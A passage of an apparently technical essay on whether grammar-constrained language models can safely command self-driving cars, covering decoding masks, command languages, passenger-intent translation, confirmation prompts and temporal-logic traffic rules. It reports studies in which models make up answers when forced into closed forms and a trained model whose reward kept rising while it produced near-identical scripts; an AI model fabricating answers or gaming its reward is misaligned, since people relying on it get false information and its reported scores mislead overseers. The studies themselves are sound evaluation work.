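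Park and colleagues also found bugs in existing tools. Some tools masked tokens that the grammar allows, and some never finished preparing simple grammars. This masking error doesn't let a forbidden command through, but it stops the model from producing a permitted one, which in a driving grammar might be "STOP".

Masking has another gap, which matters more for the premise. It ensures that the text so far can still become a valid command, not that it will. With a recursive rule, the model can keep opening brackets or adding "THEN" until it reaches its length limit. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,000 requests that each required a function call of at most 128 tokens. With ordinary masking and a sampling method that develops four candidate outputs side by side, only 95.3% of outputs in the common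 JSON format satisfied the grammar.

Their remedy is to block any token that can't lead to a complete command within the remaining budget. This raised the figure to 100% and took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary masking. A car that uses ordinary masking can get the same protection against cut-off commands by also parsing the finished string.

### A grammar with no way to decline

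Consider an invented example. A passenger says "drive on the sidewalk", and the model's probabilities for its next output are 0.90 for declining, 0.06 for RIGHT-LANE and 0.04 for STOP. The toy grammar contains no way to decline, so the mask removes the 0.90 and rescales the remaining 0.10:

| Output | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 0.90 | 0 |
| RIGHT-LANE | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
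| STOP | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 |

Under the grammar, a model that would have refused nine times out of ten instead outputs a lane-change command six times out of ten. If the software always picks the most likely token, the model outputs that command every time. The command is valid, but it doesn't show that the model would probably have refused without the grammar.

Parsing and re-prompting can fail in the same way. If the system keeps sampling answers until one is valid, it needs ten attempts on average and produces the same 60-40 split. A refusal takes effect only if the system gives up after a few attempts and does nothing.

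The grammar therefore needs a "no command" sentence, for example by adding `| "NO-COMMAND"` to the first rule. In the invented case, the model could then assign its 0.90 probability to that sentence. Whether real models do so has to be tested, and it varies greatly between models.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models about a social-media post that showed how many replies it had but none of their text, so nobody could know what the replies said. When asked in prose, GPT-5.5 made up an answer in 2% of 40 trials. When a form required it to pick a sentiment from a list, it made one up in all 40. When the list also offered "insufficient evidence", it never made one up.

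It did little for the nine open models, which had between 0.8 and 26 billion parameters and still made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials when the option was available. Usman then used constrained decoding to enforce the form, and the models could select the option with a single permitted token. In 203 trials, five open models never chose it in the fields that mattered.

Usman instructed six models in the prompt not to infer sentiment, but for four of them the instruction made no difference once the form required an answer, though each model had only ten trials. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues' safeguard, the phrase "unless it is unsafe", is the same kind of instruction.

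The type of field also mattered. In a second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a closed list in all 20 trials. In a free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available. A command grammar consists almost entirely of closed lists, so a model has very few places to express doubt.

These tests concern making up facts, and developers may have trained models more heavily to refuse dangerous actions than to avoid doing so. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) comes closer to the driving case by testing how well models choose tools from a list. Each of 200 requests appeared twice, once with a suitable tool among ten candidates and once without one, in which case the right answer was "None". The grammar always allowed "None". Lee tested three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, in English and Korean.

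Constrained decoding clearly reduced the share of correct "None" answers compared with free generation in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and clearly raised it in none. It also made the models better at picking a tool when one applied. For the smallest model in English, adding the mask to one-line answers raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43.0% but cut correct "None" answers from 59.0% to 35.5%. A developer who tests only requests that call for a command would see the large improvement but not the loss.

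Lee tested only small models. The best current models may do much better, but Usman's results for leading commercial models were mixed. GPT-5.5 always used the extra option, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 still made up answers in 90% of trials. Small models are also attractive in a car because they run on board and answer quickly.

The probability that the model places on tokens the grammar forbids may also be an easily computed warning sign. Lee recorded it for each item and found that below about 0.48 it had no relation to the harm done by the mask, while above that the harm rose steeply. In the sidewalk example it is 0.90. Driving software could compute this probability for every command and treat a high value as a refusal, although Lee did not try this, and a high value may only mean that the model was likely to begin with "Sure".

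### How masking shifts the choice among valid commands

In the sidewalk example, the model makes only one choice, so masking preserves its relative probabilities for the valid commands, and the fault is in the grammar. When a command takes several tokens, masking can also change those relative probabilities.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how masking can distort a model's probabilities, using strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model assigns equal probability to all 32 possible strings, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17 once the invalid ones are excluded. But both digits are permitted at the first step, so masking leaves them at 1/2 each. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 comes out half the time, more than eight times as often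 as it should.

To avoid this, the software would have to weight each permitted token by the probability that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid string. That probability is 1/16 for an opening 0 and 1 for an opening 1. Masking treats both as 1 because it checks only whether a valid ending exists.

The toy driving grammar has the same weakness. If a model starts to write "LEFT at the next exit", the mask permits "LEFT" and then forces "-LANE", so the car changes lanes even though the model had begun a sentence about an exit. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases as traps, in which a token looks acceptable but every valid continuation is wrong.

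Researchers have found several ways to reduce the distortion:

- Özgü and colleagues train a very small model to estimate the missing weights from information that the parser already has. Averaged over their test grammars, the output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than with plain masking, measured by KL divergence, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.
- Dang and colleagues estimate the weights with a simplified statistical copy of the language model. This was more accurate than masking at the same number of candidates, but 3 to 10 times slower than unconstrained generation.
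- Tuccio and colleagues train the language model itself to prefer good outputs that fit the grammar. Scores on three text tasks rose by 9.8 points on average with no slowdown, but every change to the grammar calls for new training.

None of these methods can restore a refusal that the grammar leaves out. They would return 0.60 and 0.40 again for the sidewalk example, even if applied perfectly.

Masking can also leave a small model too little room to reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that such a model may need to write down intermediate steps, and that a rigid format forces them into fields meant for something else. The model can then give a wrong answer in a valid format. One precaution is to let the model reason in free text and mask only the final command.

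### SchedulingDSL, a command language for cars

In *From Language to Driving*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) designed SchedulingDSL, a command language for passengers' requests. It is a domain-specific language, meaning a small formal language built for one task, and it replaces the Python scripts of the group's earlier system, which switched between motion planners.

A language model with only half a billion parameters reads the request once and breaks it into behaviors. For example, it breaks "We are about to turn, don't miss it" into decelerating, changing to the right lane, and accelerating. For each behavior, the model writes a short script that begins and ends with cruising. It writes a new script when a behavior is complete or a time limit runs out, so later scripts can account for changes in traffic.

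A script consists of formulas, which the grammar builds up from smaller ones. If ψ stands for any formula, the options are:

- a basic test, such as `gap("front") > 5*m`
- `~ψ`, `ψ₁ & ψ₂` and `ψ₁ | ψ₂`, for "not", "and" and "or"
- `ψ₁.until(ψ₂)`, which requires ψ₁ to hold at every step until ψ₂ becomes true
- `ψ.for(t)`, which requires ψ to have held without a break for at least time t
- `ψ.then(q)`, which hands control to planner q once ψ holds

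The basic tests, or safety predicates, use quantities also used in traffic engineering. These include gaps, speeds, time headway (how long the ego vehicle would take to reach the position of the car in front), and time to collision (how long until two vehicles meet if neither changes speed). Thresholds include units, which makes it harder to confuse meters with seconds.

The published script for a left lane change is close to what the passenger behind the truck needs. It requires that there be a lane to the left, that the vehicle in front be more than 2 seconds and more than 5 meters ahead, and that the time to collision with the vehicle behind be more than 1 second. The vehicle at the left rear must be at least 2 seconds from a collision, and the one at the left front must be far enough ahead or moving fast enough. If all these conditions hold, `then("Left Lane Change")` starts the maneuver.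 The script takes 143 tokens, while roughly the same logic in Python takes 622.

The language model writes these preconditions in SchedulingDSL, whereas engineers fixed them beforehand in Autoware.Flex. SchedulingDSL fixes only their form, so a script that requires 0.2 seconds instead of 2, or omits the vehicle at the left rear, is equally valid. The prompt even includes an instruction to keep the conditions minimal. Liu and colleagues are right that the language allows switching planners only when safety preconditions hold, but the model writes those preconditions.

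The system also does not strictly enforce the grammar. Liu and colleagues teach it through examples in the prompt and a training reward of 0.5 for a valid script and 1.0 for a valid script that also completes the task without a safety violation. They do not describe any masking. When training ran too long, the reward kept rising but success on unseen cases fell sharply, because the model had come to produce nearly the same script for every scene.

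The system completed 91% of 1,050 tests in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city driving. Each test paired an instruction with a 15-second traffic scenario. Most of the instructions were indirect, such as "Look at him, he is basically crawling" for an overtake. The earlier system, in which DeepSeek-V3 wrote Python, completed 84%, although DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the new system's model.

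The comparison doesn't isolate the language. The small model had special training and could rewrite its script as traffic changed, while DeepSeek-V3 had no such training and wrote one script per request. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of their own system to see what each contributed:

| Special training | SchedulingDSL | Repeated rewriting | Share of instructions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
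| No | No | No | 0.00 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.77 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.91 |

The rise in completion rate from 0.00 to 0.77 is strong evidence that a small model needs a small language. With Python, the model never completed an instruction, even after training. But the table doesn't measure safety, and it gives no collision figures for the reduced versions.

The main results suggest that the command language has little effect on collisions. The SchedulingDSL and Python systems both avoided at-fault collisions in 99% of scenarios, and both use the same underlying layer of motion planners. In the SchedulingDSL system, each planner continuously recomputes its trajectory within safety limits, and an emergency-braking planner takes over when the time to collision becomes too short.

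A test with artificial delays points the same way. Liu and colleagues made the language model respond 1, 2 or 3 seconds late:

| Delay per response | Instructions completed | Free of at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 2 seconds | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 3 seconds | 0.37 | 0.98 |

The system calls the model several times per instruction, so the delays add up and the car misses its chance to change lanes, but the collision score does not change. This is reassuring about the planners, but it also means that a good collision score is weak evidence that the scripts are good.

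The tests also contain hardly any requests that the car should refuse. Of the seven categories of instruction, "cruise" is the closest to a refusal, and it makes up under 3% of the total. Liu and colleagues warn that the system could produce a hazardous plan when given adversarial instructions, and they call for independent safety constraints before anyone uses it on a road.

### Adding the state of the world to the grammar

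An ordinary command grammar doesn't track the effects of earlier commands. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends constrained decoding to track them for household robots. To put a plate in a dishwasher, a robot must be holding the plate and the door must be open. Language models often skip opening the door, and a syntax check can't detect the omission because each action is well formed.

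Meta-Ctrl uses two automata, simple machines that move between a finite number of states. One reads tokens and checks that each action has the right form. The other reads whole actions and tracks their effects, such as what each hand holds and which doors are open. If x is the text of a plan, γ the syntax rules, β the rules about actions, and τ(x) the sequence of actions that x describes, then x is acceptable exactly when

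x satisfies γ, and τ(x) satisfies β.

Merging both sets of rules into one automaton over tokens would take about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical task, compared with 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes when they are kept separate. Meta-Ctrl also weights each permitted token by an estimate of how likely it is to lead to an acceptable plan, a correction that plain masking lacks.

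Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested the parts separately on 342 simulated household tasks, using Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Syntax masking only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Syntax and action rules, plain masking | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Syntax and action rules, search without a language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |
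| Full Meta-Ctrl | 97.7% | 90.4% |

With syntax masking alone, almost every plan was executable but useless, because the model produced the shortest well-formed plan. In a related test, its entire response to a request to turn on a light was a statement that the person was next to the light, which was already true. A high rate of valid, executable driving commands is therefore no evidence that the car does what passengers ask.

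Most of the improvement came from the rules about actions, since searching through them without a language model already reached 83.8%. On a real robot arm, all 60 plans across three tasks satisfied the encoded rules, compared with 3 of 60 from the unconstrained model. The arm completed 51 of the 60, and the other nine failed because the robot misperceived or failed to grasp an object.

A driving version could restore the transitions of the maneuver automaton and, for instance, forbid a second lane change before the first is complete. Rules about gaps and closing speeds would be harder to enforce this way. Yidou-Weng and colleagues note that their automata can't do arbitrary arithmetic on continuous quantities, and that the guarantee covers only the rules someone has encoded and the state the robot believes it is in. Traffic can also change without the vehicle acting, since a gap can close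 on its own, unlike a dishwasher door that stays open until somebody closes it.

When Meta-Ctrl can prove that no plan satisfies both the goal and the rules about actions, it drops those rules and enforces only syntax. This does no harm on a benchmark, but in a car it would switch off the safety rules whenever a passenger asked for something that no safe plan can deliver. A driving system should output "no command" in that case instead.

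The second premise already holds for the two Autoware systems, whose software runs only what its list or rule tree contains. SchedulingDSL does not yet guarantee it by construction, because it relies on training to keep its scripts valid. Masking and a final parse could provide that guarantee, but they would not fix a grammar that lacks a "no command" sentence, or a small model that doesn't use that sentence when the grammar has one.

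## Whether the valid command is the one the passenger meant

A grammar would not have prevented the crash of a Lynk & Co Z20 in China on February 25, 2026, because "headlights off" is a well-formed command, though not the one the driver meant. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) reports that the driver was on a highway at night and asked the car to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights and soon afterwards hit a barrier. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the software had apparently applied the request to every light on the car, and the driver's spoken attempt to turn the headlights back on failed.

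The third premise of the safety argument is that the valid command is what the passenger meant. Let u be what the passenger says, s the situation, and M(u, s) the set of commands that would do what the passenger meant by u in s. For small talk, the only member of M(u, s) is "no command". A command c is faithful if it is in M(u, s), whereas its validity depends only on the grammar.

A parser receives only the command c, not the passenger's request. "RIGHT-LANE" is faithful to "move over to the right" but not to "get past this thing" on a road where drivers overtake on the left. The command is identical in both cases, so the parser must accept both or reject both. A stricter grammar could block the unfaithful use only by blocking the faithful one too.

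Translations can go wrong in four ways, shown here for the passenger stuck behind the truck:

| Error | Example | Could a parser detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The car looks for a faster route instead of overtaking | No, if the action is in the grammar |
| Wrong parameter | The car changes lanes to the wrong side | Only if the value is outside the permitted range |
| Command without a request | The passenger complains on the phone, "I can't get past this thing", and the car overtakes | No |
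| Missed request | The software treats the request as a complaint and does nothing | No, because "no command" is valid |

A valid command can also be wrong in its timing. *doPlan* (2026), a dataset for language-guided driving, includes passenger requests such as "turn after that truck", where the right maneuver at the wrong moment is an error. If the grammar has a slot for the triggering event, a mistake in that slot is a wrong parameter. Without one, the condition is lost and the rest of the command still parses. "Get past this thing" has an unspoken timing condition, since the passenger presumably means "when you can".

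Speech recognition adds its own errors before the language model receives the instruction. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that a misheard word can make the instruction differ from what the passenger intended without the passenger knowing.

### Two tests of translation

Seegert and colleagues wrote 200 instructions by hand, each with its correct command. The instructions covered their five categories of request about equally, along with a further group that was outside the system's scope. Text-to-speech software read them out, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite translated the audio. Every version of the prompt described the task and the command language, but the researchers varied what else it contained:

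| Worked examples in the prompt | Vehicle status in the prompt | Correct commands |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 97.0% |
| Yes | No | 96.0% |
| No | Yes | 73.0% |
| No | No | 66.3% |

The model was wrong about a third of the time when given only a description of the language, and adding a small set of examples removed most of those errors. Adding vehicle status made little difference because most of the instructions didn't depend on context. The test is therefore a poor guide to the truck request, which depends almost entirely on context.

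Five of the full system's six errors were in the category or action. In the sixth, the system confused lateral with longitudinal acceleration, so a passenger who wanted gentler cornering might get gentler braking instead, even though the command had a legitimate field and a sensible number.

Six errors in 200 give an error rate of 3%, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The rate for real passengers could well be higher, because synthesized speech has no road noise or half-finished sentences, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not exhaustively test ambiguous requests.

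They also don't report whether any out-of-scope request became a command. Given the total, at most five errors could have been of this kind. If the out-of-scope group was as large as the others, it had about 33 requests, and between zero and 15% of them became commands. For a car that listens throughout the trip, this is a large gap in the evidence.

In a more direct test of unrelated talk, Song and colleagues gave Autoware.Flex 170 driving instructions and 30 sentences that had nothing to do with driving. Its filter for unrelated talk classified 99% of the 200 items correctly, compared with 92% when the prompt contained no examples.

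Song and colleagues report two errors in 200 sentences but not their direction. If both errors let unrelated talk through, the filter failed on 2 of 30 such sentences, or 7%; if both discarded instructions, it missed 2 of 170, or 1%. Even a perfect score on 30 unrelated sentences would be compatible with a true failure rate of around 10%. Most of what passengers say probably isn't a driving request, so the failure rate on unrelated talk could matter more than accuracy on requests. The unrelated sentence in the published prompt, "I forget my laptop!", is also easy to filter out, and "I'd never overtake here" would be a better test.

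For writing the AutoIR programs, Song and colleagues compared two sources of background knowledge, their own collection of driving scenarios paired with finished programs and the standard Autoware manual:

| Field | Correct with the paired examples | Correct with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Module | 95.5% | 81% |
| Node | 95.5% | 64.5% |
| Parameter | 93.5% | 50% |
| Value | 87% | 32% |

The last row equals the overall accuracy in both columns, so the figures appear to be cumulative. If so, 13 of the 26 wrong programs in the first column had the right setting but the wrong value. Some settings are switches, so a wrong value can reverse the passenger's request. If the passenger asks the car to stay out of the opposite lane and the program contains "true" instead of "false", the car is allowed to enter that lane, and a parser won't catch the error because it accepts both values.

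Seegert and colleagues compare their 97% with the 87% for Autoware.Flex and conclude that their system has significant advantages. The gap is too wide to be chance, but it doesn't show which system translates better, because each team wrote its own instructions and chose its own model. The target languages also differ in difficulty. An AutoIR program must specify the right part of Autoware's internals, while a program in Seegert and colleagues' language specifies only what the passenger wants. They suspect that this difference explains much of their lead, which is plausible and a good argument for the design. Confirming it would require translating the same instructions into both languages with the same model.

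The comparisons within each study are fairer, and they all show that models learn what passengers mean much better from worked examples than from documentation. But when the same developers write both the examples and the test, the results may partly reflect how well those developers anticipate their own phrasing.

### What counts as a correct translation

Small errors add up quickly when a model has to get several things right about one command. In the 2024 paper *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues had language models answer eight yes/no questions about each of 1,099 in-car commands, such as whether the command involves vehicle control or might break traffic law. GPT-4 answered 89.0% of the questions correctly but got all eight right for only 38.0% of the commands. Independent errors would have given almost the same result,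 38.7%, which is the product of its accuracies on the eight questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the way errors compound is still a reason to prefer command languages with few fields.

Some of those errors may not have been errors. GPT-4 disagreed with the reference 276 times on whether a command needed "in-cabin monitoring", nearly always because it answered yes. The prompt listed multimedia and alert systems under that heading, and most of the disputed answers cited one of these. Yang and colleagues concede that their definition was too vague to settle which answers were right. Any test of faithfulness has the same problem. Nobody can look up M(u, s), so researchers have to use their own judgment of what a passenger would have meant.

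One way to reduce this dependence is to look at what the car does. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) uses a model that chooses among prepared answers instead of writing text. The model answers four questions about each command, including how aggressively the passenger wants the car to drive and which maneuver they are requesting. This takes about 0.13 seconds, a small fraction of the time Seegert and colleagues' system needs. On a set of 138 English and Chinese commands, the model identified the maneuver correctly 98.9% of the time.

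They then ran each of 24 commands in 20 simulated highway-merging scenes and compared the driving with the same scene without a command. A request to go faster, for example, had to raise the average speed by at least 2 meters per second. The car did what the passenger meant in 93% of trials. In most failures, it changed speed in the right direction but by the wrong amount, speeding up too little or slowing almost to a stop. Negated requests such as "Don't drive too fast" succeeded in 97.5% of trials.

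The comparison with uncommanded driving matters because a car often does what the passenger wants anyway. When asked to let a merging car in, the vehicle did so in 92.5% of trials, but the merging car got in ahead in 75% of trials without a request.

Qu and colleagues also ran ten of the scenes without the four questions, passing the passenger's raw words directly to the step that picks maneuvers. Success fell from 90% to 65%, with most of the drop on paraphrases and Chinese commands. A small set of permitted meanings can therefore make translation more faithful and easier to check, if the set includes what passengers ask for.

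### Asking the passenger

The obvious way to catch a misunderstanding is to ask the passenger to confirm the command. The three-command system in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* does this for every request. Its prompt instructs GPT-4.1-mini to restate the request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and to end with the fixed question "You want me to [action], is this correct?"

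In a test on 33 requests, every output had the right form and 32 had the right command. In the other case, the system turned a request to stop into "drive more carefully", the worst kind of error a system this small can make. The test included only 11 stop requests, so the 95% interval for their error rate is wide, from about 2% to 38%.

No passengers took part, so the test measured how well requests were translated into commands, not whether passengers would confirm them. In the complete system, the passenger who wanted to stop would be asked the wrong question and could answer no. The published prompt has no instruction for handling that answer, and the car keeps driving in the meantime.

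How much it helps to ask passengers to confirm a command depends on how often they catch mistakes. If a share p of translations is wrong, and passengers reject a share r of the wrong ones, then p(1 − r) of all requests still end in a wrong command. With p at 3% and r at 90%, 0.3% of requests would. But r is unknown, and it may fall with use, since passengers who have said yes to thirty correct questions may stop listening.

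The wording of the confirmation question matters too. The prompt has no option for "none of these", so a request to "get past this thing" would probably produce "You want me to drive faster, is this correct?" A passenger in a hurry could easily say yes without knowing that the car has no command for overtaking, and the car would then speed up toward the truck.

Confirmation works best against wrong actions and against wrong parameters that the question mentions. It also catches commands that arise from small talk, though the question interrupts the conversation. If the system misses a request, it asks no question, so the passenger has to notice that the system hasn't asked. A passenger who wants the car to do something dangerous will confirm the command, because it was translated faithfully, so asking only delays the maneuver.

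Waiting for confirmation can also do harm, which the 33-request test did not measure. Translating the request takes roughly 1.7 seconds, speaking the question about 3 seconds, and getting an answer at least another second. At 80 kilometers per hour, the car covers almost 130 meters in that time, and the gap beside the truck may have closed. For "stop", the wait will usually do more harm than an occasional unwanted stop, so that command should probably skip confirmation. Seegert and colleagues' system avoids the wait by giving spoken feedback only after Autoware has acted or declined to act. This feedback can tell passengers about a mistake, but too late to prevent it.

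A better policy is to ask selectively. *TRACE* (2026) describes a test for in-car assistants, CAR-bench, in which the assistant should resolve an ambiguity itself where it can and involve the user only when necessary. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, separate two reasons for asking. An ambiguous request calls for clarification, while a clear request with serious consequences calls for confirmation. Their 202 written scenarios include 20 of each, and the models failed to choose the right response this often:

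| Model | Missed clarifications (of 20) | Missed confirmations (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 20 |

Some misses may be refusals, in which case the car would not have acted. But the two small models, which could run on board without a network connection, were much worse at recognizing when to ask.

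Qu and colleagues' system asks for clarification only when it is uncertain whether a command is unsafe. It can go ahead even when it is quite uncertain which maneuver the passenger wants, although the model returns a probability for every maneuver and a designer could easily set a threshold on those probabilities. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that keeps several scored readings of a sentence instead of only the best one, and merges those that amount to the same formula. A car could use these readings to decide whether to ask, acting if only one remained and asking if two remained with similar scores. For the truck, a useful question would be "Overtake the truck when the left lane is clear?" It includes the object, the maneuver and the condition, so the passenger can correct any of them.

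All of these translation tests produced errors, so the third premise is false as a general claim. The danger of an error depends on the command. If the software registers "right" instead of "left", a check on the planned maneuver can still prevent a collision. But such a check would not have caught the error with the Z20's headlights, because switching them off leaves the planned path unchanged.

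Lynk & Co's fix was to let drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving, according to a company statement quoted by Global Times. Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reports that industry experts called for physical backups for all safety-related controls. According to Ismail, owners of other electric cars then tried the same thing and found that most cars blocked explicit requests to turn off the headlights, but some acted on vaguer requests about "all" the lights. Those cars were presumably screening the driver's words. A rule applied to the resulting command would block "headlights off" however the driver phrased the request.

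## Writing traffic rules as formulas a computer can check

A ban on switching off the headlights at speed is easy to enforce in software because it depends on the car's speed and the state of its headlights, which the software can always read. Most traffic rules also involve other road users, periods of time, and terms that courts have had to interpret. The safety argument's fourth premise is that the formulas capture the traffic rules, so someone has to translate these elements into conditions that are either true or false.

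### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic treats a drive as a trace, which is a list of moments with the facts that hold at each one. Suppose that at five successive moments the ego vehicle is behind the truck, still behind it, to its left, still to its left, and finally in front of it. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, describe overtaking as a sequence of positions like this one and check planned maneuvers against rules written in the same terms. Three operators do most of the work:

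- G φ ("always φ") holds at a given moment if φ holds then and at every later moment.
- F φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds then or at some later moment.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds then or later, and φ holds at every moment before that.

In the truck example, G(not right of the truck) and F(in front of the truck) are true at the first moment, while G(behind the truck) is false.

Formulas can also nest operators. Lin and colleagues write "change to the left lane" as FG(in the left lane), meaning that at some point the car is in that lane and stays there. They write "accelerate" as G(a > 0.2), meaning that the acceleration is always above 0.2 m/s². Joining the two formulas with "and" comes close to expressing what the passenger behind the truck wants.

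Even a formula this short can fail to express the intended rule. In the published definition, a vehicle is in a lane if any part of it overlaps that lane. A car driving with its left wheels over the line therefore satisfies both the formula for changing to the left lane and the formula for staying in its own lane. Once someone notices the problem, they can fix it by adding the condition that the car occupies only one lane.

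A plan covers a limited time, so a formula that says something must "eventually" happen requires it to happen before the plan ends. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the software looks 2.5 seconds ahead. German law requires a driver who has overtaken to move back to the right as soon as possible, but a 2.5-second plan that ends with the car still beside the truck it is overtaking neither fulfills nor breaks that duty.

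Metric temporal logic adds time bounds to the operators. F[0,3] φ means φ holds at some moment within the next three seconds, and similar operators look back into the past. Signal temporal logic works on measured quantities and can return a number, called robustness, instead of a yes or no. For the rule "the gap is always more than 25 meters", robustness is the smallest margin over the whole drive, so a plan scores +2 if its smallest gap is 27 meters and −1 if it is 24 meters.

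Wang and colleagues scored Apollo's compliance with Chinese traffic law in this way, counting zero or less as a violation. With their μDrive rules in force, the score for one part of the law on traffic lights fell slightly but stayed above zero, a loss of margin that a yes-or-no check would not have shown.

### The German rule on distance

Section 4(1) of Germany's traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), generally requires drivers to keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. It also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason.

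In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated this section and other German motorway rules into metric temporal logic. They started from the legal sources, including court decisions and lawyers' advice, and restated each rule in precise everyday language that lawyers can still check. Then they defined the facts each rule depends on and combined them into a formula.

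Their restated rule requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane, so that it hits none of them even if several stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it, which they set at three seconds. With `o` for the other vehicle, the formula is:

```
G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o)
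   ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) )
   ⟹ keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )
```

The symbols ∧, ¬ and ⟹ stand for "and", "not" and "implies". O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment", so the second line excludes cases in which the other vehicle began to cut in less than three seconds ago. The named conditions, or predicates, have definitions of their own:

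- `in_same_lane` holds if the two vehicles overlap at least one common lane.
- `in_front_of` holds if the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.
- `cut_in` holds if the other vehicle occupies more than one lane, shares one with the ego vehicle, and is heading toward the ego vehicle's side.
- `keeps_safe_distance` holds if the gap between the bumpers exceeds the safe distance.

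The statute contains no three-second allowance. Its words "as a rule" permit exceptions, but the statute lists none, so the researchers had to add this one.

### How many meters are safe

The safe distance is the difference between the two vehicles' stopping distances, plus the distance the ego vehicle covers before it starts to brake. If v and v_o are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the one ahead, b and b_o their strongest braking, and t the reaction time, then

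d_safe = v²/(2b) − v_o²/(2b_o) + v·t.

Comparing where the two vehicles stop is enough, because the rule assumes that the one ahead brakes harder. Under that assumption, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

Lin and colleagues assume the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the vehicle ahead brakes at 12 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.4 seconds. When both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the ego vehicle needs 400/12 = 33.3 meters to stop and the vehicle ahead needs 400/24 = 16.7 meters. The ego vehicle covers another 8 meters during the reaction time, so the safe distance is 33.3 − 16.7 + 8 ≈ 24.7 meters.

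Maierhofer and colleagues used the same equation with different numbers. German drivers have a simpler rule of thumb for roads outside towns. The following distance in meters should be half the speedometer reading, according to *Abstand halten*, a leaflet from BG Verkehr, an accident insurer for the transport industry.

| Source of the figure | Ego braking | Braking of vehicle ahead | Reaction time | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
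|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 6 m/s² | 12 m/s² | 0.4 s | 24.7 m |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 0.3 s | 7.0 m |
| Rule of thumb | – | – | – | 36 m |

The two calculated distances come from the same research group and the same equation, and one is more than three times the other. Braking at 10 m/s² is realistic for good tires on dry asphalt. Suppose a car relies on that figure and follows at 7 meters, but can brake at only 6 m/s² because the road is wet. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s², the car hits it after about 1.4 seconds, while moving roughly 30 km/h faster. The formula would have been true until the vehicle ahead started to brake. A reviewer who reads only the formula can't detect this problem, because the braking figures are in a separate table.

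The required distance grows when the vehicle ahead is slower. If the truck travels at 12 meters per second and the ego vehicle at 20, the required distance is 35.3 meters using Lin and colleagues' figures. Maierhofer and colleagues define the two vehicles as sharing a lane until the ego vehicle has left the truck's lane completely, so the ego vehicle has to pull out early.

Many human drivers move closer to the car ahead before they pull out. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a German legal reference, courts excuse a temporary shortfall in distance but disagree about how long it must last to count as a violation. One court requires three seconds or 140 meters. The formula allows a shortfall only after a cut-in, so it is stricter than the courts about duration, even where the 7 meters it requires are far more lenient than the rule of thumb.

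### When a car cannot obey two rules at once

Lin and colleagues describe a car approaching a junction in a German town at 7.7 meters per second. Slowing down in its lane would avoid a collision under every movement they predict for the other vehicles, but their software rejects this plan once it adds the traffic rules. The car is going too fast to brake smoothly and still stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Restoring the safe distance would require abrupt braking, which another formula forbids without justification. With no lawful plan left, the car brakes to a standstill as a fail-safe maneuver.

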